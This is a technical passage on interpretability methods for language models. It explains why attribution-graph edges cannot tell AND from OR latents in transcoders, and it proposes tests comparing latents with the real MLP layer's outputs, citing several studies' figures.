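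Shabalin and Piotrowski report a preliminary finding from two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this to suggest that the cross-layer connections do not follow the model's computation. But a feature that the model does compute across several layers would also match no single neuron, so the correlations could come from false shortcuts or from the cross-layer features that CLTs are meant to find.

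The toy network study proposes adding up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors layer by layer, so that writing to nine layers is penalized nine times as much as writing to one. The researchers had not yet trained a CLT this way. A commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were distributed across the layers.

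## How can one test whether a latent stands for a real AND gate?

Low reconstruction error does not rule out a false gate, so a test must show that the latent fires only when both features are present and that the original layer responds to the pair differently than to the two features separately. The attribution graph where a researcher first finds a latent does not establish either condition.

### Why the edges cannot settle it

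As in the earlier "Michael Jordan" example, an AND latent and an OR latent can have identical edges, because the formula for an edge leaves out the threshold. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the formula by ignoring the latent's bias and assuming the latent is active, so the ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The result therefore only divides up the pre-activation of a latent that is already firing and, as Shi and colleagues point out, doesn't show that one latent makes another fire.

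Putting the threshold back resolves the ambiguity for one prompt. The margin is the amount by which the pre-activation exceeds the threshold. If everything else stays the same, removing an input switches the latent off when the input's edge is at least as large as the margin.

| Threshold | Edges from the two names | All other edges | Pre-activation | Margin | Gate on this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
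| 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | AND |
| 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | OR |
| 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 | OR |

The last row shows the latent from the first row in a different text, where other latents (one for sports news, say) add 0.6. Either name alone is enough to activate the latent there. So a latent can be an AND gate in one text and an OR gate in another. If some of the 0.6 comes from error nodes, we can't tell which property of the text supplies that part.

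Graphs also contain only active latents, which hides gates of the form A AND NOT B. When B is present, the gate's latent is inactive and has no node. When B is absent, B's latent has no node, so the gate seems to depend on A alone. Ameisen and colleagues had this problem with the latents that make Claude 3.5 Haiku say it can't answer. They found these latents by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the unknown Michael Batkin and looking at every latent active on at least one of the two.

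### Reading the weights against the threshold

The easiest test needs no new text. A researcher multiplies the weight from each input latent by that latent's typical activation, adds the products for each combination of inputs, and compares each sum with the threshold to get a predicted truth table.

For features that are single tokens, Dunefsky and colleagues use a shortcut called de-embedding. They take the dot product of a latent's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which shows how much each token contributes directly. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were pieces of mostly Polish surnames, such as "kowski" and "zyk". The same calculation can be applied through an attention head to score each earlier token. For a "Michael Jordan" latent in an early layer, one could check whether the score for "Michael" or "Jordan"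 alone exceeds the threshold.

Interference makes the weights between latents harder to interpret. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that never fire together. When Ameisen and colleagues examined a latent that promotes the names of games, many of its largest weights connected it to latents with no clear relation to games. They then sampled 1,000 latents and found that, even among the most extreme positive weights, a significant share connected latents that never fired together on any of 150 million tokens.

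Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two latents fire together removes many of these connections. But a latent that reliably suppresses another will seldom fire with it, so this filter can also remove the negative weight that makes an A AND NOT B gate. The weights also describe only the transcoder, not the MLP layer itself.

### Four kinds of input

The next test measures the latent's activation on text with both features, with only A, with only B, and with neither. An AND latent should fire only on text with both.

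Shabalin and Piotrowski come close to this with their probes for two-word phrases, which cover every group except "neither". They use AUC to measure how well a single latent or neuron separates the phrase from text with only one of its words. AUC is the probability that a random example of the phrase scores higher than a random example with only one of the words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.988 for transcoder latents and 0.891 for neurons.

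These scores don't distinguish an AND from an OR, and neither does the earlier finding that the best latent's strongest example contains the phrase 75.6% of the time. An OR latent that computes ReLU(a + b) has an activation of 2 on the phrase and 1 on either word alone, so its AUC is 1 and its strongest examples contain the phrase. The 75.6% figure shows which phrase a latent responds to most, but one of the words might also activate it weakly. Checking this requires measuring how often the latent fires on each word alone.

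The two measures can also give different results. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared an ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B with a Matryoshka one, which is trained so that smaller subsets of its latents also work by themselves. The AUCs were similar, but the example that activated the latent most strongly contained the target phrase for 2.6% of phrases with the ordinary transcoder and 21.7% with the Matryoshka one. So a latent can separate a researcher's chosen examples well and still respond most strongly to something else.

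The examples with one feature should include its strongest occurrences, which can activate a simple AND latent by themselves.

The latent's pre-activations can also show where the gate is computed. If the latent reads the two features separately, its pre-activations for "both" and "neither" have the same sum as those for "only A" and "only B" (the parallelogram constraint), and the latent's own threshold creates the gate. If the first sum is clearly larger, an earlier layer has probably already combined the features, and the latent is only passing on the conjunction.

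### The same inputs in the original layer

The tests so far would give the same results for a false gate as for a real one, because they examine only the transcoder. To test the model, a researcher runs it on the same four kinds of input and records the MLP layer's actual output. The part of that output that lies along the latent's decoder vector d is

f(x) = MLP(x) · d / (d · d)

On this scale, a latent with an activation of 1 contributes 1. The interaction term is f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which Google DeepMind called the non-linear excess. The table shows what different layers would produce for a latent that behaves as a perfect AND gate.

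| Input | Latent's activation | Layer with an AND gate | Layer that handles A and B separately | Layer with an OR gate | Layer that suppresses A without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Only B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Interaction term** | **1** | **1** | **0** | **−1** | **1** |

In the example of a fused latent, the layer handles A and B separately, with one neuron writing u for A and another writing v for B. The fused latent writes u + v, and u alone covers half of that. The latent has an interaction term of 1 and the layer has 0, so the latent does not stand for a real AND gate.

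The last column shows why the four values matter, and not just the interaction term. This layer computes −ReLU(a − b), so it writes nothing when both features are present and subtracts 1 when A occurs alone. If the residual stream already contains the amount a along the same direction, the total is a correct AND. The model therefore has a real gate, but a latent that fires on "Michael Jordan" misdescribes how it works, because the layer writes nothing when both features are present.

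The interaction term can mislead in other ways:

- **It can be positive without a threshold.** A gated neuron that multiplies a + b by itself outputs 4, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs. The interaction term is 2, although either feature alone produces some output.
- **Shared neurons produce it for the wrong pairs.** In the earlier layer with six features and ten neurons, the reading for A AND B is 1/2 when A and C are present and 0 when only one of them is. The pair A and C thus has an interaction term of 1/2 along a direction that belongs to another pair. A result for one pair means little without results for other pairs that share a feature with it.
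- **Normalisation produces it too.** Many models rescale the residual stream to a fixed length before the MLP layer reads it. Suppose that A and B have length 1, the rest of the stream has a squared length of 2, and all three are perpendicular. After rescaling to length 1, a plain sum of the two features reads 1 with both present and about 0.58 with one, so its interaction term is about −0.15. The effect is smaller when the two features make up less of the stream.
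- **It covers one direction and two strengths.** A gate that writes perpendicular to d has an interaction term of zero. Calculating the interaction term for the whole output vector and comparing its direction with d solves this problem, but a response to features of intermediate strength needs separate tests.

There are two ways to produce the four inputs (A and B together, A alone, B alone, and neither). Changing the words keeps the text natural, but also changes the attention patterns and everything that earlier layers compute. Subtracting the directions for A, B, or both from the layer's input keeps everything else the same, but it requires knowing those directions and can produce vectors that never occur in real text. If the two methods agreed, that would be stronger evidence than either alone.

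Suppressing one latent and observing the next latent is a much weaker test, because the method nearly guarantees that the result will agree with the graph, as in the addition experiments. The test has to measure the original MLP layer's output.

### Inputs that the training text lacked

A latent that stands for a real AND gate and one that doesn't can fire on the same tokens throughout the transcoder's training data, so the inputs most likely to separate them are ones missing from that data. For example, if a surname always follows the same first name in the training data, a latent for the surname and a latent for the full name fire on exactly the same tokens. Telling them apart requires an input that pairs the surname with a different first name, such as the name of an invented person.

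Removing one part of a memorised input works in the same way. In Olah's toy model of absolute values, suppose that the latents have the forms given earlier, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) for the memorised input and ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2) and its counterparts for the single coordinates. The results are then:

| Input | Model's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
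| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The transcoder is correct on the memorised input and on single coordinates, which dominate sparse training data, but it produces only half the output on the combination in between.

A mismatch on unusual text can occur even when the gate is real. The transcoder may have no latent for something else in the text, and the layer's own shared neurons may interfere with one another in ways that ordinary text seldom triggers. Comparing the mismatch with the transcoder's error on similar text that lacks the pair would help separate these causes.

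### Perturbing a whole graph

No study of a language model appears to have run all four kinds of input through both a conjunction latent and the MLP layer its transcoder replaces. There are broader measurements of how well transcoders follow the model's computation.

Ameisen and colleagues switched off the latents in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much each later latent changed in the model. They compared each change with the influence the graph assigns to the connection between the two latents, counting all paths. The rank correlation was 0.72, so connections that look strong in the graph usually have strong effects.

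This correlation pools all kinds of connections, but the individual results could help to identify gates. In the example with edges of 1 and 1, each name has half of the influence, whether the latent is an AND or an OR. Switching off the "Michael" latent lowers the activation by 100%, from 2 to 0, if the latent is an AND with a threshold of 1.5, and by 50%, from 2 to 1, if it is an OR with a threshold of 0.5. Switching off an input of an AND gate should therefore have a larger effect than the input's influence suggests.

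In a second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the model and inside the replacement that the graph describes, and compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error must be at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so at this point the replacement gets the size of the response nearly right and most of the error is in its direction. The errors grew from layer to layer, especially the errors in size, and larger dictionaries did somewhat worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly responsible for the size errors.

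A moderate error can flip a gate's output. If both edges into the AND latent are 25% too small, its pre-activation falls from 2 to 1.5, and it no longer fires. The graph is therefore more reliable for a gate whose inputs lie one layer back than for the last gate in a long chain.

### Comparing latents with neurons

A conjunction latent that copies a single neuron is easier to trust, because the model has a unit that does the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 open transcoders, counting a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of the same neuron. The copies tend to fire on only part of the text that activates their neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy fired about a third as often as its neuron.

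They also compared Jacobians, the tables of slopes that Olah proposed matching during training. In the same layer, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real layer's. The copies alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the layer's own strongest neurons.

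This gives some reason to distrust conjunction latents, since latents for two-word phrases mostly have no matching neuron and so belong to the group with the poor score. The evidence is weak, though, because the measurement used only about 8,000 tokens. A phrase that occurs 8 times per million tokens would appear about 0.06 times in such a sample, so the result mostly describes frequent latents. The phrase probes also used early layers, where copies of neurons are scarce.

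Even an exact Jacobian can't distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate if it is measured only on text that contains both features. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) (AND) and ReLU(a + b) (OR) have the same slopes when a and b are both 1. Slopes, like attribution edges, describe a latent that is already active, so the test must also include text with only one of the features.

Another common check is to train a second transcoder from different starting weights and see which latents recur. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 had a close match in the second run, and only about 13,000 were copies of neurons. Many latents therefore recurred without matching any neuron. Recurrence makes it less likely that a latent is an accident of its starting weights, but it doesn't rule out a fused latent, because the same loss on the same data rewards the same fusion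 in every run.

An experiment on addition shows why it helps to remove inputs together as well as separately. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of the layer's output. Of these, 63 closely matched the neurons and the other 24 matched them loosely.

| Latents removed | Accuracy on addition |
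|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The 24 loose matches | no noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

The paper concludes that the loose matches are artefacts of incomplete training. But if these latents did nothing, removing all 87 should lower accuracy no more than removing only the other 63. The interaction term is about −45 percentage points, which is negative as in an OR gate, where either input is enough. The loose matches may partly back up the other latents, or both groups may add to the right answer's score, so that the model fails only when it loses too much of the total. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but the scores of the possible answers could.

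### Checking against known neurons

In the sparse language model of Korznikov and colleagues, whose neurons are known, the transcoder's encoder vectors matched the neurons less closely than its decoder vectors did, with average cosine similarities of 0.564 and 0.709. The encoder vectors matter more for a gate because they determine when a latent fires. In the other versions the researchers trained, with different levels and forms of sparsity, the encoder vectors' similarity ranged from 0.42 to 0.59.

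These values are far above chance, since the best match among 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.23. But they are too low to identify a gate. If a neuron computes A AND B, its input weights point along the sum of the two feature directions. Even a latent that responds only to A would then have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with that neuron, which is higher than 0.564.

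A perfect match would not be enough either, because an AND and an OR of the same two features have the same encoder vector and differ only in bias. Korznikov and colleagues did not compare biases, and a neuron in their model fires only if it is also among the eight most active. In their published comparison, they looked only at directions in one layer and did not test which combinations of features activate a neuron and its matching latent, although the released models would allow that.
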